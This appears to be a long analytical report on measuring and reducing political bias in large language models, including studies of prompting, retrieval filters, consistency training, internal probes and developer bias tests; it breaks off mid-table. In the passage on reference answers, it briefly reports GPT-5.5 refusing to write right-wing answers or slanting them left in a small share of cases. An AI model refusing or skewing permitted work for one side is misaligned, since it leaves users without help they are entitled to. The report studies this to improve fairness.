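An instruction can reduce bias only if the model follows it. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tested how far partisan instructions, rather than neutral ones, move a model's answers. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidising art. In the system prompt, they told each model to answer as a left-wing or right-wing political consultant.

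Most of the models, including GPT-4.1, gave nearly the same answers in both roles, and spelling out the left's or the right's position on nine issues made little difference. Only GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a small Gemma 2 model changed their answers. Putting a few political questions with partisan answers into the user's message as examples produced larger shifts, particularly on economic questions and in newer and larger models.

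If a model's answers stay the same when its system prompt changes from "left" to "right", the word "neutral" will probably not change them either. However, the yes-or-no format may partly explain why the answers stay the same. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in unexpected directions, which suggests they were reacting to the form of the questions as well as the politics. In the budget experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, hidden instructions strongly affected even the much older GPT-3.5. An agency that wants to know whether a neutrality instruction works would have to test it on the model it is buying, with the kind of requests its staff will make.

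Testing would also have to cover every language used, since a change of language can shift a model's stance, as Alali and colleagues found. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) studied how language affects neutral writing. They generated about 74,000 passages with 11 models from five countries, covering 14 topics in 16 languages. Some passages supported a position, some opposed it and some were neutral. For each combination of model, language and topic, they measured where the neutral passages fell between the supporting and opposing ones.

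Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also tended to shift in the same way across languages and topics, with a mean correlation of 0.61 between each model's neutral point and the average of the other ten. An agency that found Spanish answers less neutral than English ones therefore could not count on another vendor's model to solve the problem.

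### Balancing what the model reads

Many chatbots search for documents and base their answers on what they find, so even a well-instructed model may give a slanted answer because its sources are slanted. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, using 210 controversial questions and four models from different companies. They added documents to the search collection that were accurate but argued only one side. An LLM from a different family scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and the researchers averaged the scores. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the material on a topic, all four models' answers moved toward the side those documents favoured.

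The researchers then put a filter between the search and the model. It labelled each document as supporting, opposing or neutral, passed on two supporting, two opposing and one neutral, and added an instruction to avoid bias. The filter moved the average score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350, depending on how many documents the researchers had planted and which side those documents favoured. The researchers left refusals out of the average, so the filter could not improve the score by making models decline to answer.

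Yang and colleagues point out that a prompt can't add evidence for a side that is missing from the documents. This limits what an instruction can do in any product that relies on search, however good the model is. But a fixed quota makes sense only where both sides deserve equal space, which is why the researchers chose questions without a single accepted answer. An average of zero is also an imperfect measure, because it could come from balanced answers or from equal numbers of one-sided answers in each direction.

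### How Political Consistency Training works

Training changes the model itself, so it can affect answers that an instruction doesn't reach. Phan and colleagues designed a method called Political Consistency Training and applied it to Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They prepared about 1,000 training prompts in four steps:

1. They took roughly 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and had an LLM pick out the 500 or so with a clear left-right divide in US or Western politics.
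2. From these topics, an LLM wrote 500 helpfulness prompts of the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a policy, position, movement or person associated with one side.
3. The researchers also made 500 framing prompts of the form "Tell me about X", such as one about the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.
4. For each framing prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers that sounded objective, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant.

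During training, Qwen wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them using separate instructions for the two kinds of prompt. The training then made the higher-scoring answers in each group more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

On helpfulness prompts, the grader scored answers from 0 to 5. Refusals, evasions and generic claims received a negative reward, and only answers with specific evidence could receive a positive one. The grader gave the top score to answers that kept to the requested position in a measured tone and showed awareness of strong opposing arguments. Qwen could therefore learn to mention the other side briefly without abandoning the task, which may be why Qwen, unlike Claude, did not become less helpful.

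On framing prompts, the grader compared each answer with the two reference answers and rated it from 1 (as left-wing as the left reference) to 5 (as right-wing as the right reference). An answer in the middle earned 4 points, a somewhat slanted one 2, and a strongly slanted one 1. The grader also awarded points for substance, giving 3 to an answer that weighed the evidence and reached a real conclusion, 1 to an answer with a vague conclusion, and none to a bare list of facts or empty remarks.

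The researchers multiplied the two numbers. The table shows why this matters.

| Answer to a framing prompt | Framing points | Substance points | If added | If multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Balanced, with a vague conclusion | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
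| Balanced but empty | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores for balance and substance gives an empty answer no reward, and extra balance raises the reward most in answers that already have substance. If the scores were added instead, an empty answer would receive as much reward as a detailed one with a strong slant, and the model could get a steady reward by saying nothing.

Mixing framing prompts with helpfulness prompts has a similar purpose. According to Phan and colleagues, training on framing prompts alone pushes a model toward hedging, while training on helpfulness prompts alone pushes it toward agreeing uncritically with the user.

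To earn full marks on "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi" in this design, the model has to evaluate her, although the user asked only for information. The evaluation can be qualified and can credit both sides, but Rozenshtein's weak neutrality rules out firm, unsolicited positions on contested issues. Someone who applies that rule strictly could object to many of the answers this training rewards.

### What the training changed

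After training, Qwen scored higher than every commercial model that Phan and colleagues compared it with on both consistency scores.

| Qwen3-14B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's paired prompts | 4% | 0% |
| Position on a scale of US policy preferences | −8.1 | −5.0 |

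Both consistency scores rose steeply, so the training avoided the trade-off that the prompt had produced in Claude. It did not eliminate bias, since a Sentiment Consistency of 61.5% means that the average pair of answers still scored 0.77 on the grader's scale from 0 to 2.

The improvement may partly reflect training for the test. The training and test graders used the same list of slanting techniques, and "Tell me how good X is" appears in both sets of prompts. Phan and colleagues reduced this risk by grading the main results with GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini, which had graded the training. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.6% to 45.2%, a little over half the gain measured with GPT-5.5. The gain depended less on the wording of the prompts. It was at least 32 percentage points on each of the five templates, including requests for evidence and for an argument,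 which the training prompts did not use.

Anthropic's paired prompts are a better check because they come from another company and use quite different templates. On these prompts, Qwen's even-handedness, the share of pairs in which it gave comparably helpful answers to both sides, rose from 82% to 98% after training. The best commercial model in the comparison scored 91%. The choice of test also matters a lot. Before training, Qwen was 82% even-handed but only 20.9% consistent in sentiment, because two answers can be equally helpful while their wording favours one side.

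The researchers also tested how the model traded off people's lives. From a large number of its choices between outcomes, they estimated how many people from one group it valued the same as a given number from another. Before training, the value it placed on people of different political orientations differed from the value it placed on moderates by a factor of about 28 on average. After training, the factor was about 5. This is still far from equal treatment, but the training prompts contained no such choices, so the model had learned something broader than how to write matching essays.

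Policy preferences changed less. On Phan and colleagues' forced-choice scale, which compares a model with simulated American politicians, Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, level with Claude Opus 4.7 and still clearly on the Democratic side. This is unsurprising, because the training rewarded consistent treatment, not particular policy choices. A model can therefore help both parties' supporters equally well and still favour one party's policies when a tester makes it choose. A regulator using a forced-choice test would probably call the trained model left-leaning, while one using paired prompts would call it highly even-handed.

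### How far the result extends

Qwen3-14B is much smaller than the models behind popular chatbots, so the method might not improve a leading model as much. Qwen also started from a lower Sentiment Consistency than any of the commercial models in the comparison, so it had more room to improve. The results also don't show that training works better than prompting in general, because Phan and colleagues tested the prompt on Claude and the training on Qwen, rather than both on the same model.

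The topics come from American and Western politics, and each test consists of a single request. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly addresses bias within one exchange. In a long conversation, a user may reveal a political opinion while asking for help with something else, and the model might then help less or flatter the user.

The reference answers are a less obvious weak point because they define the political centre. If Gemini wrote a strong left-wing answer and a mild right-wing one, the midpoint between them would lie to the left, and Qwen would learn to treat it as balanced. The researchers therefore audited four models as possible writers. An LLM judged 97.6% of Gemini's pairs different enough to use, but only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. In 1.9% of cases, GPT-5.5 also refused to write the right-wing answer or slanted it to the left, but it never did the equivalent with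 the left-wing answer. The audit guards against choosing a model that won't write one side's answer, but it doesn't establish that the two answers in a usable pair are equally far from the centre. Phan and colleagues suggest that people could write and label reference answers in future.

It is also unclear how this training affects accuracy. The graders reward named statistics, dates and court cases but aren't instructed to check whether these are true, so a model could in principle score well with an invented figure. Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting some models to use more facts and evidence made them less accurate, so the risk is realistic. Anyone who adopted this training to satisfy the American order, which requires truthfulness as well as neutrality, would need to test factual accuracy before and after.

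### Smaller gains and missing experiments

Extra training doesn't always make a model's news summaries much more neutral. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) describes NeutraSum, a summariser whose training included two separate penalties for departing from neutrality. On one bias measure scored by an LLM, where lower is better, its summaries scored 2.88, compared with 2.89 and 2.90 for two earlier systems built for the same purpose and 2.34 for summaries by human experts. NeutraSum did slightly better on some other measures but was still well behind the experts. When the researchers dropped either penalty, the reduction in bias became unstable.

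Results were more encouraging when the researchers introduced the slant themselves. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studied summaries that a biased user instruction had pushed toward one side. Prompting the model to reason step by step brought the summaries close to their original neutral level. For stronger attempts to introduce bias, the researchers had the model repeatedly review its summary and remove slanted passages. They also showed that further training could make the model somewhat resistant. These methods restore a model to its starting point, so they would not correct a slant it already had.

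Researchers know less about how changing a model's training text affects its political slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with the politics of their training data, but left the effect of modifying that data to future work. The experiment would be expensive, since researchers would have to train at least two models from scratch on different data and compare them. Without it, researchers can't tell from the correlation how much slant filtering or rebalancing the text would remove.

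### What remains inside the model

A model that gives balanced answers may still contain partisan patterns learned from its training text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026), a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, looked for such patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Tam compared the base version, which only continues text, with the post-trained version.

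*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used a probe to predict the party of the author of each of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. As Llama processes a tweet, each of its 32 layers turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet at random, it scored the Republican tweet higher about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The model's internal numbers therefore contained more information about partisanship than its answers did.

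The probe's weights define a partisan direction among the model's internal numbers, and a text's score measures how far the text lies toward the Republican or the Democratic end. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to both versions of Llama. Most were on political, historical or scientific subjects, and a few were on everyday ones, such as how to cook a steak. The standard deviation of the scores, which measures their spread, was 0.235 in the base model and 0.07, less than a third as large, in the post-trained model.

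Post-training also changed the model's answers. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", so it took different sides on different topics. The post-trained model described the Medicare proposal and summarised arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. Tam reports that the post-trained model gave neutral answers to all 84 prompts.

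The post-trained model still contained the partisan direction. Tam broke down the model's internal numbers into thousands of features and identified five that corresponded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. On these prompts, the five features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the post-trained one. When she strengthened political features inside each model, the base model's text became partisan but the post-trained model's text stayed balanced. She concludes that post-training stopped the partisan patterns from affecting the model's writing but did not delete them.

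This result has several limitations. Tam built the probe on the post-trained model, and she warns that the base model's scores don't accurately measure its partisanship. Meta's post-training also taught Llama to answer questions, format its responses and behave as an assistant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for neutrality. Some of the narrowing may reflect a more uniform style, since the post-trained model used 65% fewer features overall. Nearly all the post-trained model's scores were also slightly on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. Tam traces part of this to a feature for formal writing with numbered lists, a style that Republicans in Congress happened to use more.

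Post-training has had the opposite effect on other measures. Potter and colleagues, cited by Phan and colleagues, found that models preferred Biden to Trump more strongly after post-training. Tam suggests that such findings may come from forcing a model to choose, since her open-ended prompts let Llama present several views. If she is right, post-training can make a model's ordinary answers more balanced while making its forced choices more partisan.

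A model needs information about what Republicans and Democrats tend to say if it is to write a fair speech for each, or recognise and avoid a loaded phrase, so an internal partisan direction isn't a bias in itself. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam suppressed this direction in the post-trained model while it was writing, but this didn't reliably remove the partisan slant. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a plain description of his career, but one about Medicare for All still came out conservative and one about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam thinks partisan information may be spread across more than one direction, or may re-emerge at later stages of processing.

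Trained neutrality may not last if the partisan patterns survive, because a change in how the model uses them could bring slanted answers back. In the same paper, Tam could make the post-trained model's answers favour either party by intervening in its internal numbers. An ordinary user can't do that, but Tam argues that a long conversation might have a milder effect as the model picks up signs of the user's politics. This remains a prediction, since her comparison used only single unfinished sentences. Phan and colleagues also cite work by David Rozado showing that a small amount of further training can move a model to almost any point on the political spectrum.

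All this evidence about the inside of a model comes from one small system that is more than two years old. Larger models and other training methods may behave differently, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini because their developers don't release the weights. Outsiders can still retest the answers whenever a developer updates a model or a contractor customises it, and their tests can include long conversations with users who have made their politics clear.

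## Tests that developers run on their own models

Developers can test their models in ways that outsiders can't, because they control every setting and can sample real conversations. A US federal agency buying an LLM may ask the vendor how it tested the model for bias and what it found. The agency doesn't have to run its own test, so the vendor's score may be the only measurement of bias it sees. OpenAI and Anthropic both published bias tests of their own models in the autumn of 2025, shortly before OMB issued its guidance.

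### What the companies want from their models

Each company built its test around its own neutrality policy. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists how Anthropic wants Claude to behave on Anthropic's platforms. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where people lack a factual or moral consensus. If a user asks, it should also make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that the people who hold them would recognise and support. The policy therefore combines expressing no opinion with treating both sides equally, two of the definitions of neutrality described earlier.

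Anthropic pursues these aims partly through the system prompt and partly through "character training", a kind of post-training that rewards answers for matching written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. A third, to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", doesn't fit perfectly with the policy that Claude should write the best case for a position on request. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it revises the traits regularly.

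Customers who build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these standards and can configure the model to reflect their own views. A federal contractor's version of Claude may therefore treat politics differently from the one on claude.ai.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) commits the company to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, "with the user in control". The commitment comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. A model may copy a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage of the issue and facts should stay the same whatever the user's politics. This is close to what Fisher, Appel and colleagues call uniform neutrality.

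### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One pair, for example, covers Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The prompts span nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes, evaluations of evidence and requests for the model's opinion.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, the share of pairs in which both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair fails if the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The other two measures are how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

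| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

The models rank differently on the other two measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 refused most often (9%), followed by Opus 4.1 (5%) and Sonnet 4.5 (3%), while Grok 4 almost never refused.

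An even-handedness score does not show which side a model favors. GPT-5 failed about 11% of the pairs, but its score would be the same whether the weaker answers all went to conservatives or were split equally between the parties. Only the first would be partisan bias, while the second would be closer to inconsistent quality. An agency that wanted to know which problem a model had would have to ask the vendor for the failed pairs, broken down by which side got the weaker answer.

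### Which gaps between models survive a margin of error

Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be luck. If each pair is a separate pass or fail, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two models is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of independent pairs.

Choosing n is difficult because the nine pairs for each topic may not be independent. A model that writes a weak essay for one side of the abortion debate may well write a weak story for it too. If the nine pairs always passed or failed together, they would carry no more information than one pair, so n would be 150 instead of 1,350 and every margin of error would be three times as wide.

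| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin with 1,350 independent pairs | Margin with only 150 independent topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | 1 | ±1.4 | ±4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | ±1.6 | ±4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 5 | ±2.1 | ±6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 6 | ±2.0 | ±6.1 |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 7 | ±2.0 | ±5.9 |
| GPT-5 and Llama 4 | 23 | ±3.0 | ±9.1 |

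Llama 4 is clearly behind, and GPT-5 is clearly behind Gemini and Grok, whether the pairs or only the topics are independent. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4.5 is more even-handed than GPT-5 holds if the pairs are independent but not if only the topics are. The right assumption is probably somewhere between these two, so the claim is likely but not certain. Among the top four models, even the largest gap is clear only if the pairs are independent, and Anthropic treats the four as about equal.

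These calculations use only the published averages. Because every model answered the same prompts, someone with the individual results could compare the models pair by pair and might get narrower margins. Anthropic released the prompts and the grader's instructions, so anyone can rerun the test to produce individual results.

### The grader and the settings

A margin of error accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for mistakes by the grader or unequal treatment of the models. Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious risk, so Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the answers with the same instructions. Sonnet 4.5's grades on whether a pair of answers was even-handed matched Opus 4.1's 94% of the time and GPT-5's 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

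Some of the 92% agreement would occur by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The actual agreement is well above that, but the graders still disagree on a sizable share of the difficult cases. Graders that agree may also share a bias, as the *PoliticsBench* experiment suggested.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where Claude and GPT-5 differed as graders, based on 250 prompts. They differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, or when both were helpful but one was noticeably more persuasive. Claude graded such pairs as failures. Llama's 66% therefore partly reflects a strict standard of equal treatment, though most readers would probably agree with Claude about an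 answer that ignores the request.

The difference in system prompts is a bigger problem for the ranking. Anthropic tested its own models with the claude.ai system prompt, to which it had just added instructions to behave as its policy describes. Grok and Llama also had their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic used public prompts where it could find them, and it acknowledges that prompts "can appreciably influence model even-handedness". In the later experiment by Phan and colleagues, a version of Anthropic's political passage raised Claude's Sentiment Consistency by more than 11 points. The difference in prompts could therefore explain part of GPT-5's five-point deficit. However, Gemini came first without a system prompt, so lacking one doesn't necessarily lead to a low score.

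The reasoning settings differed too. Grok reasoned before answering, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with little reasoning and Claude with none.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from the main US parties' platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions: a neutral one, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. In the charged questions on the southern border, for example, the liberal user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the conservative user complains of an invasion and wants to send in the military.

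The test does not compare the answers in pairs. A version of GPT-5 grades each one by itself for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- escalating, which means repeating and amplifying the user's political stance;
- expressing a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for one side;
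- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The grader then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two earlier models, and says that GPT-5's scores are about 30% lower, but gives no margin of error for the 30%. A 30% cut would lower GPT-4o's score to about 0.075. The share of avoidable bias this removes depends on the lowest score a good answer can get. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate the objectivity it wants did not score zero. If they averaged 0.05, a hypothetical figure, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the avoidable bias.

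The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. The bias was usually a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation. In every family of models tested, charged liberal questions biased the models more than charged conservative ones did. The models may go along more readily with angry liberals. But the five questions on a topic differ in content as well as slant, so some of the difference may come from how OpenAI wrote them. A test with closely matched questions could separate the two explanations.

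Escalation is also a different fault from favouring a party. A model that encourages angry users from both parties equally would do badly on OpenAI's test but could do very well on Anthropic's. Companies can therefore publish honest results that a buyer can't rank against one another.

Two features of the test limit what a buyer can conclude from a good score. OpenAI excluded answers that use web search, although Yang and colleagues found that one-sided documents can tilt a model's answers. OpenAI also says it designed the evaluation to "test and train" its models, so later scores may overstate how much the models have improved on other questions.

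### One response in ten thousand

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Nearly all of those responses were not about politics, so the share of political responses that are biased could be much higher, depending on how common political chats are.

OpenAI doesn't give that share, but Anthropic has published one for its chatbot. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. The next table assumes, hypothetically, that exactly 0.01% of responses are biased and that all the biased ones are political.

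| If this share of responses is political | Then this share of political responses is biased |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 5.75% | 0.17%, or about 1 in 575 |
| 1% | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 0.51% | 2%, or about 1 in 50 |
| 0.1% | 10%, or 1 in 10 |

The middle rows are only a rough guide to ChatGPT, because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted responses, and the two companies' users may differ. OpenAI's figure is an upper limit, so each figure in the right-hand column is too. Even so, the same headline number could mean that bias is negligible or that anyone who often discusses politics would encounter it.

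The share of conversations about politics also changes with the news. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10% of US conversations on claude.ai touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If ChatGPT's share rose from 5.75% to 10%, its overall rate of biased responses would rise by about three-quarters without any change in the model.

An average over all traffic can also hide bias in the requests that matter most. In its October sample, Anthropic found that about 0.01% of US conversations involved asking Claude whom or what to vote for. Even if a chatbot gave slanted advice in every such conversation, the average would barely change.

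OpenAI's estimate may miss some bias because, in real traffic, the grader normally has only the model's treatment of one side to score. Even the reference answers score above zero, so "signs of bias" must mean a score above some cut-off, and a different cut-off would give a different percentage.

### Scores from 2026

Anthropic has continued to report results from its paired-prompts test as it releases new models. The scores appear to have risen, but the company changed the test conditions during that time.

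| Date | Even-handedness | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94% | With the system prompt, without extended thinking |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 within about a point of one another | With the system prompt, after a change in how the test handles answers in unusual formats |
| September 1, 2026 | Mythos 5.1 98.3%, Mythos 5 94.9% | Without a system prompt, after further updates to the test |
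| October 14, 2026 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 99% | Unclear |

The June figures come from the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, where Anthropic says the change in handling formats also slightly altered older models' scores. Anthropic found that all three models were more even-handed with extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, though in November 2025 it had found no significant benefit from this. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of the prompts and acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6.

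The comparison in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more informative, because it covers Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 under the same conditions and without a system prompt. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos is available only to approved customers. Out of 1,350 pairs, Mythos 5 failed about 69 and Mythos 5.1 failed about 23. The 3.4-point gap exceeds the margin of error if all the pairs are independent (±1.4 points), but not if only the topics are independent (±4.1 points). Anthropic attributes the improvement to better results on requests for funny stories that argue for a political position and on requests to convince the user of something.

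Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%. The two changes may be linked, because a pair in which the model refuses one request can't be even-handed. If so, the newer model may have improved mainly by refusing fewer requests, and the older model's failures may have had little to do with ideology.

The 99% figure is less well documented. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, attributes it to Anthropic's October post on the midterms in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), but found no record of the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model only as "slightly more even-handed" than Opus 5.

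Anthropic's scores can be safely compared only when the models were tested under the same conditions, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were. The 94% score was measured with a system prompt and the 98.3% score without one, the test changed at least twice, and the models differ in size and purpose. The rise from 94% to 99% is therefore not reliable evidence that bias declined.

The test is also becoming less useful for comparing leading models because their scores are near the maximum. When models fail only one or two pairs in a hundred, and two capable graders disagree about eight in a hundred, changing the grader can affect a score more than changing the model. An agency that required a score of 95% in 2027 would probably exclude very few leading models. Anthropic would need harder prompts or a stricter definition of equal treatment to tell them apart.

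### Policies older than the order

None of these results shows that Trump's order reduced bias. Anthropic has trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, and has reported an assessment of political bias for each new model since February 2025, five months before the order. OpenAI also asked for objectivity in its Model Spec before the order. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed the order, so the order had little time to influence the model's training.

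These policies may still have been a response to politics. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reports that, before the order, technology companies were adjusting their rules to answer Republican complaints and suit a changed political climate.

The order could have affected what came later. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to include guidelines on neutral terms and unsolicited opinions. The company published its test that same week, seven days before the deadline for OMB's guidance. Anthropic may have been preparing for federal buyers, but the timing is equally consistent with wanting credit for over a year of work on the problem. Running the current test on models from before July 2025 would at least show whether progress sped up afterwards. Anthropic's early assessments can't be used for this because staff did them by hand,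 before the company automated the method.

### Neutrality on other measures

A model can also score well on a developer's test but badly on an outside one. Grok 4 came second in Anthropic's ranking, with 96%, but in the late-summer survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Both findings can be true, because a model can help both sides equally and still lean to one side in its own answers, as Qwen's results showed.

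The tests also don't measure accuracy, which the order's truth-seeking principle requires. Anthropic's policy calls for accuracy too, but none of the company's three measures checks whether the evidence in an answer is real. OpenAI's grader allows for factual disagreement with a user but scores bias, not accuracy. A vendor that submitted only these results would give an agency no evidence of compliance with the truth-seeking principle, one of the two Unbiased AI Principles.

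Both companies concentrated on American politics. Anthropic tested each model with single short prompts and gave every topic equal weight, regardless of how much people care about it. Its own usage data suggest that this mix differs from real use. During the midterms, most people who used Claude for election questions wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but people asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding. Voters tend to know little about these contests, and in the GPT-3.5 experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, a slanted model shifted opinions on similarly obscure topics. A score averaged over essays, jokes and stories about national controversies is a weak guide to how Claude would describe two little-known candidates for a county court.

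## Released models before and after the American order

Developers' own tests don't show whether bias fell after July 2025, because the companies changed the test conditions along with the models. Outside researchers who tracked released models found a small drift to the right that began before the order, no steady improvement in how equally models treat the two sides, and many one-sided left-leaning answers as late as June 2026. Their results don't show how much of any change the order caused.

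### A drift that began before the order

ChatGPT's underlying models were already moving right on some tests before Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025. Five months earlier, Euronews (2025) reported on a study by Chinese researchers who had given the Political Compass Test to several of these models more than 3,000 times each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still scored as left-wing and libertarian, but both showed a "significant rightward tilt" over time. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) followed OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and found that newer models leaned less to the left, although some bias remained.

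Comparing models released before and after the July 2025 order would be misleading if OpenAI's models were already becoming less left-leaning, because their scores for left-leaning bias would probably have kept falling without it. To credit the order, researchers would need to find that the decline sped up.

In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. They drew the questions from real changes in regulation. The answers were mostly neutral, but they drifted to the right, and the drift increased over time. Nogueira and colleagues describe it as small overall but larger for certain topics and models. It often coincided with the release of a new model version. The models also hedged more over time.

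The design makes it hard to tell how much of this drift is due to the order. The order and OMB's memo came about 20 weeks apart, so a 36-week series covering both would leave only about 16 weeks for the periods before the order and after the memo. All three companies also had agreements with the Pentagon from July 2025, so the series has no company without federal business for comparison. Finally, the questions concern live regulation, so a new model version may answer differently just because its training data covers more recent events.

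The Brookings researchers found less movement when they tested seven chatbots in the autumn of 2025. They used the Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, and copied the wording of a 2024 study by David Rozado to compare their results with his. They asked each question three times in new chats and used the most common answer. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly moved right, and only on the Political Compass Test. Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

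Grok's shift shows that a model's answers can change around the time of the order for other reasons. According to the Brookings researchers, *The New York Times* compared the versions of Grok that xAI released in May and July 2025 and found that answers to more than half of its questions had moved right. The order was also issued in July, but the researchers attribute the shift to xAI's own adjustments, made while Elon Musk was complaining publicly about Grok's answers.

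### Moving right and becoming less biased

A move to the right reduces bias only if the model started left of centre and doesn't overshoot. Even then, a model's average position can reach the centre while many of its answers remain slanted. Phan and colleagues used a score called Sentiment Consistency to measure whether paired answers match in tone and framing. Their grader also records which side each biased pair favours, but the score doesn't include that direction. The invented results below show why a tester needs both the score and the direction.

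| Invented model | Pairs that favour the left | Pairs that favour the right | Pairs with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
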